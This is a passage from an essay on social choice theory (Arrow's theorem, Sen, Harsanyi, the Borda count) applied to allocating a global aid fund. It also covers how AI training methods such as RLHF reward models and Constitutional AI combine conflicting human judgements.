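Majority voting is only one rule, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other could do better. In 1951 he set out conditions that a rule for combining rankings should meet. Their modern form is:

1. The rule works for any rankings that people might hold.
2. It always produces a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
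3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the shared ranking does too.
4. The order of two options in the shared ranking depends only on how people rank those two.
5. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Each condition sounds modest, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five when a group is ranking three or more options. Better surveys or faster computers would not help, because the conditions contradict one another.

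The three groups help explain why. Suppose the first and third groups always get their way when they agree. Both prefer water to clinics, so the shared ranking puts water above clinics. Only the third group prefers schools to clinics, so if the shared ranking puts schools above clinics, that group has prevailed against the other two. Otherwise, clinics are at least level with schools, and since water is above clinics, it must also be above schools. Only the first group wants that, so in this case the first group has prevailed against the other two.

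By the fourth condition, that group will win whenever people are divided in the same way over the same pair, whatever they think of the remaining option. The group also has power over other pairs. For example, it might be able to put water above schools against everyone else's wishes. If its members rank water first, schools second and clinics third, while everyone else puts schools first, the shared ranking has water above schools because the group prefers it, and schools above clinics because everyone does. Water must therefore be above clinics, however the others rank those two. Repeating such steps gives the group power over every pair. If the group is then split in two, similar reasoning shows that one of the halves has the same power. We can start with the whole population, which always gets its way under the third condition, and keep splitting the winning half until we reach one person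 who always gets their way.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) proves that any rule that meets the other four conditions will, for some set of individual rankings, produce a cycle through every option, not just some of them. The rule then cannot even identify a first choice. The proof does not establish how often real populations hold such rankings.

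Allan Gibbard studied rules that relax one of Arrow's conditions by requiring society's strict preferences to be consistent but not its ties. Under such a rule, society can be indifferent between water and clinics, and between clinics and schools, yet still prefer water to schools. If the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, it must create an oligarchy, a group that prevails whenever its members all agree and in which each member can block any social preference that goes against their own.

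The Borda count gives up the fourth condition. It gives an option one point each time someone ranks it above another option. Suppose two villages rank water first, followed by clinics, schools and roads, while a third swaps water and clinics. Water scores 8 and clinics 7. If the third village pretends that water is its last choice, water falls to 6 and clinics win, although no village has changed its mind about which of the two is better. Borda reputedly replied that his scheme was for honest people. The weakness matters for AI too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a common way of training AI systems on human comparisons ranks answers much as a Borda count would.

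People could also grade the options instead of ranking them. If each person calls a project "essential", "useful" or "unimportant", the fund can order the projects by their middle grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and Arrow acknowledged the possibility late in life. But a similar impossibility theorem applies if people may have very different standards for awarding the grades. The method needs one community's "essential" to express as much importance as another's, which requires the kind of comparison between people that Arrow had ruled out.

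### Counting how much is at stake

Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility (how well an outcome satisfies them) to another's. Many economists of his time agreed. Lionel Robbins had argued in 1938 that "no common denominator of feelings is possible", because nobody can look into another person's mind. Arrow's rules therefore use only each person's ranking of the options.

Sen traces the impossibility to this lack of information. Suppose Paul wants some of Peter's money and Peter wants to keep it. Their rankings are the same whether Paul is starving or wants to buy another luxury car, so a rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike. A rule could distinguish them if it also used other information, such as Paul's and Peter's incomes.

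Now suppose the fund can measure how much each project would help each of the three groups, on a scale that means the same for all of them.

| | Water | Clinics | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain to the first group | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Gain to the second group | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Gain to the third group | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| Total if the second group's gains are three times as large | 15 | 16 | 14 |

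The groups still rank the projects as before, and a series of votes would still produce a cycle. But this no longer prevents a choice, because water does the most good in total. Each project brings one group a gain of 1 and another a gain of 3. The remaining gain is 9 for water but only 4 for clinics or schools. If the groups start out equally badly off, any impartial rule that favours larger gains will therefore choose water, even if it does not add the gains up. If the first group started out much better off, weighted priority could favour schools, which overtake water once the first group's gains count for less than three-eighths as much as the others'.

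Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when a rule takes into account how strongly each person prefers one option to another, unless the rule can also compare those strengths between people. Without a common scale, the second group could triple all its numbers by reporting its gains in smaller units, which would put clinics first.

However, a rough common scale can be enough. Sen cites the emperor Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined losses, even if nobody can measure either exactly. In the table, water stays ahead unless the fund has understated the second group's gains by a factor of more than about 2.7, or the third group's by more than six.

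Comparing utility between people makes a consistent choice possible but does not guarantee a fair one. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even rules that can compare people's gains in utility as well as their overall levels must ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Comparing needs across people and cultures

Whether the fund should trust its table depends on where the numbers come from. Sen has two replies to Robbins's doubts about comparing feelings. He cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that people can hardly understand anyone else's mind without comparing it with their own. He also points out that the fund can instead compare how well nourished people are, what illnesses they have, whether they can read and how long they live. Researchers have also tried to infer wellbeing from spending patterns and questionnaires.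 Sen admits that all of these methods are easy to criticize.

A list of objective needs supplies part of what the fund requires. If a woman in Sudan and a woman in Malawi each get 500 kilocalories a day less than their bodies need, their need gaps are the same size, even if they speak different languages and feel differently about hunger. Doctors can check whether both are losing weight or falling ill. The comparison rests on human biology, which varies between people but much less between cultures, so comparisons of needs like food and water are often fairly reliable across the world.

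The list is much less useful for comparing one need with another. In the table, the first group's gain of 9 might come from safer water and the third group's 4 from better schooling. Including both water and schooling in the list establishes that both gains matter, but not that the first is more than twice as large. Doyal and Gough could trace both back to their two basic needs, health and autonomy, but someone would still have to decide how much illness is as bad as a given loss of autonomy. Planners who use the list to produce a single score are assuming an answer to that question.

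People will disagree about the answer, which brings back a version of the original problem. Sen notes that if comparisons between people are value judgements, combining different people's judgements about them looks like another social choice problem. Suppose one panel gives top priority to water for the first group, a second to clinics for the second group, and a third to schools for the third. The panels' rankings could form a cycle, just as the groups' own rankings did. A community that rejects formal schooling may also reject the third group's 4, and no medical test can correct it.

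The case for comparison is therefore strongest where people agree about the harm and can measure it. A fund can say with confidence that a starving child is worse off than one who has missed a term of school. It has much less basis for saying that a year of safe water is worth exactly three years of schooling, even if it calls both of them needs.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi argued for combining people's interests by adding them up. His argument starts from how people choose between gambles. A person's preferences fit expected utility theory if we can assign each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. These numbers are the person's utilities.

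Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences fit expected utility theory, that society's do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The indifference assumption means that society's utility can depend only on individual utilities. An even gamble between two outcomes lies halfway between them on each person's utility scale, and it must also lie halfway between them on society's. Apart from a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking, only a weighted sum always has this property.

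The theorem allows unequal weights and does not determine what they should be. If people's utilities share no common scale, giving everyone a weight of one is no more equal than the second group tripling its numbers. This matters when engineers use the theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify training AI systems to maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities, and takes the weights as given. The paper also develops versions that limit how much any person or group can be harmed, which a plain weighted sum would not do.

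Society's preferences may not fit expected utility theory, either. In the earlier case of two equally hungry people and one food pack, handing the pack to one of them scores the same as tossing a coin for it if both people have equal weight. The American economist Peter Diamond objected that the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi could treat the unfairness of having no chance as part of the outcome, but the fund would then have to measure that unfairness too.

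Sen and the economist John Weymark raised the deeper objection that Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles and may not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose two cautious people each regard a guaranteed wellbeing of 4 as just as good as an even chance of 1 or 9. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 for wellbeing levels of 1, 4 and 9 describe this attitude, since 2 is the average of 1 and 3. One policy would leave both people at 4, while another would leave one at 1 and the other at 9. Utility adds up to 4 under either policy, so Harsanyi's sum treats them as equally good. Wellbeing adds up to 8 under the first and 10 under the second, so a utilitarian would choose the second.

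In this example, Harsanyi's sum favours equality more than utilitarianism does, and behaves like weighted priority. Defenders can answer that the risks people would take are the best available evidence of how much outcomes matter to them, so utility measures wellbeing as well as anything could. The theorem cannot prove this claim about wellbeing, and the claim is doubtful in practice, because two people may be harmed equally by hunger but differ in how willing they are to gamble. The theorem gives anyone who accepts its assumptions a good reason to use some weighted sum, but it does not prove utilitarianism.

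### When rights conflict with unanimous preferences

Arrow's third condition, which economists call the Pareto principle, requires the shared ranking to follow unanimous preferences. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that this seemingly indisputable condition can conflict with even a very small amount of personal freedom.

His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two men, Prude and Lewd. As Econlib retells it, Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. In the example, each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book.

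- Prude's right puts nobody reading it above Prude reading it.
- Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it.
- Lewd's right puts Lewd reading it above nobody reading it.

These three judgements form a cycle, so society has no best option. They conflict because each man has preferences about what the other reads. A fund that asked communities to rank one another's diets, religious practices or family sizes could have the same problem. Mapping Ignorance reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's result to people who describe and understand the same events differently, so cultural differences in how people see a choice do not remove the problem.

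Comparing the strength of people's preferences helps with Arrow's theorem, but it does not help here. Sen argues that a person's claim to choose what they read rests on the choice being their own. Lewd would still have the right to read the book even if Prude's aversion to him reading it were ten times as strong as Lewd's desire to read it.

Gibbard proposed letting people give up a right when exercising it would lead to a worse result for them. Prude could then agree to read the book and Lewd could agree not to. Both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. But enforcing the bargain would mean checking that Prude had read the book, which would intrude on personal freedom. Sen would instead qualify both principles and decide which should take priority in a given case, taking account of how people themselves would balance freedom against getting what they want.

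The safest course for the fund is to keep private choices out of the survey. The fund can ask people whether a district needs a clinic without asking whether their neighbours should use contraception. This prevents the clearest conflicts, but not all of them, because spending on clinics affects what people can do in private.

### Aims that should not count equally

Prude and Lewd are meddlesome, but some people want others to suffer. Suppose the second group ranked water last because it wanted the first group to leave the district. A rule that counted everyone's preferences equally would reward this hostility. Harsanyi argued for adding up utilities, but he excluded preferences that stem from malice, sadism, envy or resentment.

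Dworkin, whose insurance test set limits on health care, went further and objected to counting any preference about what other people should get. This excludes spite, but also the generosity of a voter who puts vaccines for strangers' children ahead of a road for herself. Dworkin's reason was that counting her preference would in effect give those children an extra vote, which children without such sympathisers would not get. The exclusion is reasonable when the fund is measuring how much each person stands to gain. It makes less sense when the fund asks people which priorities would be fair, because that question is about other people's claims.

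The fund cannot tell from a ranking alone why a group chose it. The second group might put water last out of hostility, or because it already has a well. The fund would have to ask for reasons, which people can disguise, or measure needs directly. If it measured how much illness each group suffered from dirty water, the second group's hostility would not affect the result.

Expensive tastes raise a different problem. If the fund tried to make everyone equally satisfied, a person who could enjoy only champagne and fine food would receive far more than someone content with bread and water. A person with an intestinal disease may also need more food than others to reach the same level of wellbeing. But the sick person would be harmed without the extra food, so a theory based on needs can justify giving them more without doing the same for people with expensive tastes.

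The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people may deserve compensation for expensive tastes that they did not choose and cannot easily give up. For example, a displaced family whose religion forbids the cheapest ration needs food as much as its neighbours do, and a ration it will not eat does not meet that need. A fund should therefore usually pay for a plain alternative, even if it costs more.

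The opposite problem arises when people adapt to deprivation, because they may then ask for too little. Sen studied a 1944 survey of Bengal, taken after the great famine, in which widows hardly ever described their health as indifferent while widowers complained about theirs a great deal. He also found that people in the Indian states with the worst schools and health services tended to report the least illness, while people in Kerala, one of the best-provided states, reported the most. A fund that allocated health care by such answers would favour widowers over widows, and Kerala over states with worse services.

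These comparisons do not prove that every widow had lowered her expectations. Better education and more visits to doctors could also help people in Kerala recognise illnesses that others miss. Either explanation makes reported health a poor guide to need, so the fund would do better to use medical examinations and death rates.

Correcting for adaptation can become an excuse for ignoring what people say. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and they rightly object when outsiders assume that they have merely learned to expect less. Officials could use the same assumption to dismiss any inconvenient answer. It is better to look for evidence of harm that does not depend on whether people are content, and to offer help that they are free to refuse. If medical checks show that the widows are anaemic, the fund has a reason to offer treatment even though they did not ask for it, but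 this does not justify changing how they live because the fund thinks they should want something else.

### An incomplete shared ranking

All these difficulties grow when the fund insists on ranking every option against every other. It could instead rank one option above another only when every reasonable way of weighing the needs gives that order, and leave the remaining pairs unranked. Sen recommends partial comparisons of this kind. Sometimes they are enough to identify the best option. Otherwise, they can still rule out the worst ones.

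The earlier choice between preventing deaths and paying for school, with its three blocks of 4 million dollars, illustrates the method. Suppose people disagree about the right weight, but everyone thinks preventing a death is worth between 100 and 5,000 years of schooling.

| Block of spending on survival | School years given up per death prevented | Judgement at a weight of 100 | Judgement at a weight of 5,000 | Shared ranking |
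|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | Survival | Survival | Survival |
| Second | 200 | Schools | Survival | Open |
| Third | 20,000 | Schools | Schools | Schools |

People whose exchange rates between lives and schooling differ by a factor of 50 can therefore agree on how to spend two-thirds of the budget. Their agreement covers the gravest need, since the first block prevents 2,000 deaths, and avoids the extreme results of strict priority. Nobody has to accept a precise exchange rate, which the fund could not justify.

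A weakness of the method is that requiring every view to agree gives each one a veto, much as in Gibbard's oligarchy. One person who believes in strict priority for survival would reopen the third block, and someone who thought preventing a death was worth only ten years of schooling would reopen the first. The fund therefore has to decide which views are reasonable enough to count, and people can dispute that decision. It can defend excluding the second person fairly easily, because very few people would let a child die to give ten others a year of school. Excluding believers in strict priority is harder to defend because they can appeal to the importance of life, though they would have to explain why 40,000 children should miss a year of school to prevent two deaths.

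The fund also has to spend the second, open block of the budget. It could divide the money, draw lots, or let the people affected choose between uses within their own district. None of these methods identifies a correct answer, and a vote among several options could still produce a cycle. But mistakes would do less harm than in the first block, and the fund could choose differently the following year. It should settle the method before anyone knows which projects will benefit. Otherwise, whoever controls the order of the votes could decide how the money is spent.

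## How AI training combines the judgements of many people

Developers of language models already combine many people's judgements, although they rarely think of this as voting. They pay annotators to compare a model's answers, and the annotators often disagree. Training produces a single model from these conflicting choices, and the training method determines whose view prevails. If the fund asked such a model whether a district should get water, clinics or schools, the answer would depend partly on that method.

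### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has four steps:

1. Developers collect prompts, such as "What should this district fund next?", and have the model write several answers to each.
2. Annotators look at two answers at a time and pick the better one.
3. Developers pool these choices and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives every answer a score.
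4. They adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. This assumes that the chance of a person picking answer y over answer z depends only on the difference between the two rewards, r(y) and r(z):

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent.

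The formula does not represent differences between annotators. If 51 of 100 people want roads and 49 want wells, the reward model gives roads a lead of 0.04. The lead would be the same if all 100 people thought the two projects almost equally good. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the method treats conflicting choices as noisy evidence of a shared truth. This makes sense when there is a right answer, such as whether a piece of code works, but not when people disagree because they have different needs.

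Adjusting the language model can then turn a tiny lead into a decisive one. In the simplest case, training multiplies the original chance of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so they add up to one. β measures how hard the developers push towards high rewards. Suppose the model was equally likely to recommend roads or wells before this adjustment. With β at 1, it now recommends roads 51 per cent of the time, which matches the split among the annotators, but with β at 100 this rises to 98 per cent.

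The reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, to prompts that no annotator has seen. A small group's choices are therefore used in place of those of users who never took part.

### Why rewards follow the Borda count

The survey by Halpern and colleagues covers an ideal case in which developers know what share of the population prefers each answer to every other, and the reward model can give each answer any score at all. In this case, the rewards rank the answers by Borda count. The Borda score of an answer y is the average share of people who prefer it to a rival z drawn at random from the other answers:

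B(y) = average over z of P(y over z)

The proof relies on when training stops. If the reward model predicts that an answer will win less often than it does, training raises the answer's reward, and if it predicts too many wins, training lowers the reward. Training is complete when the predicted win rate of every answer, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual one:

B(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

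Every answer is compared with the same pool of alternatives, so the right-hand side depends only on r(y) and increases with it. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had found the central equation by 1929, while working out how to score tournaments.

Suppose 100 people compare three answers about what a fund should pay for. Of these, 35 rank clinics first, then water, then roads. Another 25 rank water first, then clinics, then roads, and 15 rank water first, then roads, then clinics. The remaining 25 rank roads first, then clinics, then water.

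| Answer | Share who prefer it to water | To clinics | To roads | Borda score | Score if a second answer also recommends roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | – | 40% | 75% | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Clinics | 60% | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Roads | 25% | 40% | – | 32.5% | 38.3% |

Clinics come first, and 60 people out of 100 prefer them to either alternative. Now suppose the model writes another answer that recommends roads in slightly different words, and people are evenly split between the two versions. Water overtakes clinics even though nobody has changed their mind, because more people prefer water to roads than prefer clinics to roads, and roads now count twice.

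This can easily happen, since language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same few answers. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. It works, but the designer must first decide how to measure closeness. A fund would face the same decision when listing its options. If it divided health into five projects and left education as one, it could change how two other needs rank against each other.

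The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over options that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. This may make a general-purpose assistant's answers bland. It could help a fund avoid projects that one community would hate, but it could also rank a clinic that only a remote minority needs below a project that everybody mildly likes.

Actual reward models also fall short of the ideal case because they compute all scores from one shared set of parameters, so changing the score of one answer changes others. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This happens when a closer fit to many contested comparisons outweighs an error on a unanimous one. Such a ranking violates the condition in Arrow's theorem that the shared ranking must follow unanimous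 preferences. The proof does not establish how common these failures are.

Some developers reduce each comparison to a majority verdict before they train the reward model. In the ideal case, this ranks answers by how many other answers they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Clinics would then stay first in the example, no matter how often the model repeated the roads answer. But a majority of 51% would count as much as a majority of 99%.

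### Roads for 51 people or wells for 49

Pairwise comparisons leave out how much each person would gain, as the roads and wells example shows. Suppose that 51 people have safe water and would each gain 1 unit of welfare from a road. The other 49 have no safe water and would each gain 10 units from wells. The road would produce a total gain of 51 units and the wells 490. If everyone always reports the option they prefer, 51 per cent choose the road and the reward model ranks it first.

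Noisy answers can reverse this result. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with their own gain in place of the difference in rewards. Someone with a gain of 1 then picks the road only 73 per cent of the time, while someone with a gain of 10 almost always picks the wells. The wells win with about 63 per cent of the pooled choices. They would still win as long as people who slightly prefer the road picked it less than about 98 per cent of the time.

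It would be unwise to rely on this, because annotators may be perfectly consistent about things that hardly matter to them. Even when noise does reflect strength of preference, it cannot reflect very large differences, because nobody can choose the wells more than 100 per cent of the time. If 70 people slightly preferred the road and 30 needed the wells, the road would win 51 per cent of the noisy choices, although the total gain would be 70 from the road and 300 from the wells. The road would still win if each of the 30 gained 1,000 from the wells.

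Other methods share this difficulty with the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical win rates even when different options would do them the most good, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with the gain from it. Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated how much welfare a method can lose in the worst case. This loss grows as people's choices become more precise, and no method that takes one comparison from each person can avoid this.

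A method called Nash learning, which skips the reward model, has the best worst-case guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in pairwise comparisons. If three equal groups' preferences among water, clinics and schools form a cycle, the method recommends each option a third of the time. This treats a cycle fairly, but it doesn't help the 49 people without water, since the road still beats the wells by 51 to 49.

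More information about each person helps more than a better formula. One comparison per person cannot show whether a population is indifferent or split between two strong, opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild assumptions. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel. A fund can solve the problem more simply by measuring people's need gaps directly.

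### One vector for a model's effects

Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to calculate a given system's effect on everyone's welfare if the fund has learned how much each person cares about each feature of a decision. They describe each option by its features, which for a food donation might include how poor the recipient's area is and how large the recipient organisation is. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, and they estimate the weights from that person's choices.

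For each question the system will face, they take the difference in features between the two options. They subtract one half from the probability that the system picks the first option, multiply the difference in features by the result, and average over all the questions. The resulting impact vector records how far the system shifts each feature of the outcome compared with tossing a coin. To find a person's gain, they multiply the person's weight on each feature by that feature's number in the vector and add up the results.

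Suppose a system's impact is 0.3 on poverty and 0.2 on size, so it steers food towards poorer areas and larger organisations. Someone with weights of 10 on poverty and 1 on size gains 3.2. Someone with weights of 1 and −4, who wants small organisations to get the food, loses 0.5 and would be better off with a coin toss.

A limit on harm is easy to add in this form. The designer requires each person's gain to stay above some floor, then chooses the impact vector with the greatest total gain among those that meet every floor. The floor could be zero, so that nobody does worse than under a coin toss, or it could let each person lose up to 5 per cent of their maximum possible gain. It could also be set at the highest level that everyone's gain can reach at once. To protect a group, the designer applies the floor to the group's average weights. The solution is an ordinary weighted sum in which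 people who would otherwise fall below the floor count for more.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this on the choices that 2,387 annotators made between language model answers, in a dataset spanning five countries. Maximising total welfare left some annotators worse off than random choice would have, as did standard training on human feedback. Setting a floor under each person's welfare prevented these losses but lowered the average gain, mostly because of a few people whose preferences were hard to accommodate. A floor protects those people whether they have an urgent need or an unusual opinion, so it can give one person with unusual opinions a great deal of power over everyone else.

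"Welfare" here also means only how well the system follows an annotator's opinion. Someone who compares two kidney patients has an opinion about who should get the organ, but usually does not need a kidney. The calculated gain therefore does not measure whether a patient survives. A floor for annotators would protect only the annotators, so if the fund wanted to protect hungry people from harm, it would have to include those people's own interests in the calculation.

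### False reports

Once a system considers how strongly people feel, they have a reason to exaggerate. The 51 people who slightly prefer the road could claim a gain of 100 each, and the 49 without water could respond by claiming 1,000. A rule resists false reports if nobody can ever get a result they like better by misstating their preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that voting separately on each question meets this test, provided that an additional vote for an option never makes the system less likely to choose it. Each person reports only which side they are on, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. Drawing one person at random and following their wishes, which economists call a random dictatorship, also meets the test. A single model can reproduce the average effects of this rule, exactly or as closely as the designer likes, by varying its answers in the right proportions.

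These rules discourage lying by ignoring how strongly people hold their preferences, so they can perform badly when a minority has much more at stake. In the roads and wells case, a random draw would choose the wells 49 per cent of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship may achieve almost none of the possible gain in total welfare in such cases.

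They then measured the loss on real choices, comparing a random dictatorship that gives everyone an equal chance with the greatest total welfare possible.

| What people were choosing between | Welfare lost | Average split between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need a kidney | 15.7% | 83 to 17 |
| Answers from language models | 26.0% | 80 to 20 |
| Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 76 to 24 |
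| Groups of people and animals in a road accident | 41.8% | 71 to 29 |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but disagreed about how much. Their choices about food could still often conflict, because someone who cares most about poverty and someone who cares most about distance will choose differently when the poorer recipient is further away.

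Both datasets are limited as guides to a global fund. The food data came from 19 people with a stake in one charity, 412 Food Rescue, who made 45 comparisons each. The kidney respondents made about 400 comparisons each, and when the same pair of patients came up again, they changed their answer 6.9 per cent of the time. The patients' descriptions included weekly working hours, which would not count under a rule based purely on need. The linear formula for utility seems to be a smaller problem. A more flexible formula predicted the kidney choices better, but using the linear one reduced welfare by only about 1 per cent.

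Standard training has the same average effects as drawing an annotator at random for each question, provided developers train on the same kinds of question that the system will later face and do not push it further towards high rewards. This resists false reports when annotators always report the option they prefer. But noise in their answers, which also lets the wells win, allows someone to gain influence by answering more firmly than they feel.

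### Alternatives to combining preferences

Many critics think better formulas cannot fix the standard method, because preferences are the wrong thing to combine. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) objects that preferences mix what people care about with impulse, addiction and social pressure, and leave out people's reasons. For example, a parent who ranks school first might want a safe place for the child during the day or a route to a job. If a fund knew which, it could look for a cheaper way to meet that need.

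The most ambitious alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under this proposal, an AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together. It would then act where those wishes agree. This addresses some of the problems with asking people what they want. A widow who has learned not to complain about her health might ask for treatment if she knew what good health was like, and a donor who understood the effects of dirty water might put wells ahead of roads.

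But nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation or check its result. Different ways of idealising a person could lead to different wishes, and choosing between them requires judging what counts as an improvement. If idealised people still disagreed, Arrow's theorem would apply again to combining their rankings. The proposal is more useful as a reminder to inform people before asking what they want than as a method of allocation.

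AI-assisted deliberation is a more modest way to inform people's preferences. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine collects the opinions of a small group, drafts a statement that most members might endorse, and revises it after they criticise it. In experiments in Britain published in 2024, participants chose its statements over those of human mediators more often than not. Such a system could help a district agree on its priorities, but people can all endorse a statement that leaves the hard choice open. "Nobody should go hungry and every child should learn" would probably win wide support without settling how to spend the 12 million dollars.

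Developers can also train a model on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by the AI company Anthropic, a model uses a list of principles to compare answers, and its judgements replace many of the human ones. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose principles for such a list and vote on them, then trained a model on the result. Anyone can read and challenge written principles, unlike the scores of a reward model.

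Drafting the principles still requires combining people's preferences, and someone has to decide what happens when two principles conflict. Edelman and colleagues criticise this approach because vague principles can fail in new situations and need constant patching. For example, "meet basic needs first" would have the same weakness as the minimum core, which covers food, clinics and primary schools without ranking them. They propose giving values more structure, including the reasons behind them, so that a system can apply them to new cases. They acknowledge that this is still mostly theoretical.

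*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate norms for its social role, and that the system should be aligned with those norms. People who disagree about the good life can still agree on how a judge or a nurse should behave. They might also agree that an AI allocator must be impartial, refuse bribes, hear every claim and give reasons. This is a promising way to set limits on an allocator.

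Negotiating norms is less promising as a way to produce a global ranking. Tan and colleagues reject the aim of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity, and want many systems that each follow their own norms. A food agency and a school fund could both follow their norms well without settling how much money each should have. Negotiation can also favour the strong, because donors can walk away from the talks while people who depend on their food cannot.

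In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a different objection to negotiated norms, that the parties may agree on something harmful. They argue for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their aggregated preferences. In their view, people want AI to be accurate, honest, lawful and competent, but in the moment they reward answers that flatter them. They conclude that developers should treat these four qualities as minimum requirements that no local preference can override. A system that meets them may adapt to different cultures and present a range of reasonable views.

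Part of their case is factual. They cite surveys in which typical respondents in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated and overestimated global extreme poverty. A fund that followed such respondents' priorities without correcting their beliefs could spend money on problems that were smaller than the respondents thought. Another part of the case is moral. They cite an estimate that about 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent discipline in a given month, and argue that a system should not endorse a practice just because it is common.

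Critics reply that the floor reflects Western values and lacks the legitimacy of a democratic choice. Kazeev and Phan answer that accuracy can be checked against reality and competence against outcomes in any culture, and that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. This answer is convincing for accuracy but weaker for competence, because someone has to choose which outcomes to measure. The floor also leaves out some important protections. Hitting children at home is still lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, so honesty and lawfulness alone would not stop a system from recommending it there. Kazeev and Phan can appeal to evidence that it damages children's development, but they would then be relying on a judgement about harm.

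They also accept that the floor does not determine which legitimate goal to pursue. An education policy, for example, could aim at higher earnings, personal autonomy or social cohesion, and they leave that choice to the user. Choosing between food in Sudan and schools in Malawi involves the same kind of conflict. Their standards would make an adviser to the fund more reliable, but would not determine what the fund should pay for.

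### Which methods could rank the needs of everyone

| Approach | What it could give the fund | Largest trial or use |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | A full ranking, by Borda count in the ideal case | Training of widely used language models |
| Impact vectors with floors | A rule for repeated choices, once someone sets the weights and floors | Calculations on four existing datasets |
| Extrapolated volition | A ranking, where idealised wishes agree | None |
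| AI-assisted deliberation | Priorities that a group endorses | Experiments with several thousand people in Britain |
| Publicly drafted principles | Limits and broad priorities | About 1,000 Americans |
| Norms for a role | Rules of conduct for each allocator | A research proposal |
| Aspirations | Standards of accuracy and honesty | Partly in use, since developers already train for these qualities |

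Human feedback is the only method that has both produced complete rankings and been used at a large scale, but developers have used it to rank answers, not to divide a world budget. Widespread use is also weak evidence that a method represents people's values. Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives because of the company's claims about Constitutional AI, although nobody had independently evaluated those claims.

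The most workable choice for a fund would be to measure needs directly and have the people affected deliberate to narrow down how much each need should count. That would probably give a partial ranking. Floors could then protect recipients, as long as the fund defined them by hunger or illness rather than opinions.

Whichever method it chose, the fund would have to decide whom to ask. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so asking four times as many people would halve the error. But this holds only if the sample represents the people the system will serve. Adding more Americans to a panel of Americans would not reveal what people in Somalia need. People without internet access or a widely used language are easy to miss, and young children and future generations cannot answer at all. Some developers now use AI models in place of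 human annotators, and Smart and colleagues warn that this could remove ways for people to contest a system's values.

Even with a perfect sample, the fund would have to decide how much the neediest people's views should count. A random sample of 3,000 people worldwide would include only about 20 from Sudan, and most of those would not be living in a camp. The fund could recruit more displaced people, but it would then need to choose whether to give their answers extra weight in the final ranking or use them only to understand their needs better.

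## How aid and vaccines have been rationed worldwide

The UN already compares the needs of people in dozens of countries every year, mostly through expert assessments rather than votes. The result is the Global Humanitarian Overview, an appeal to donors that the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian Affairs (OCHA) compiles from separate plans for each crisis. It is the closest existing equivalent of a fund for all of humanity, but OCHA controls little of the money. Donors decide how much to give, and often who receives it.

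### How the UN decides who is in need

The UN and its partners measure hunger with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which sorts households into five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and catastrophe. A family in the crisis phase faces serious food shortages or has to sell essential possessions to eat. Analysts give each area the worst phase that at least 20 per cent of its households have reached or passed.

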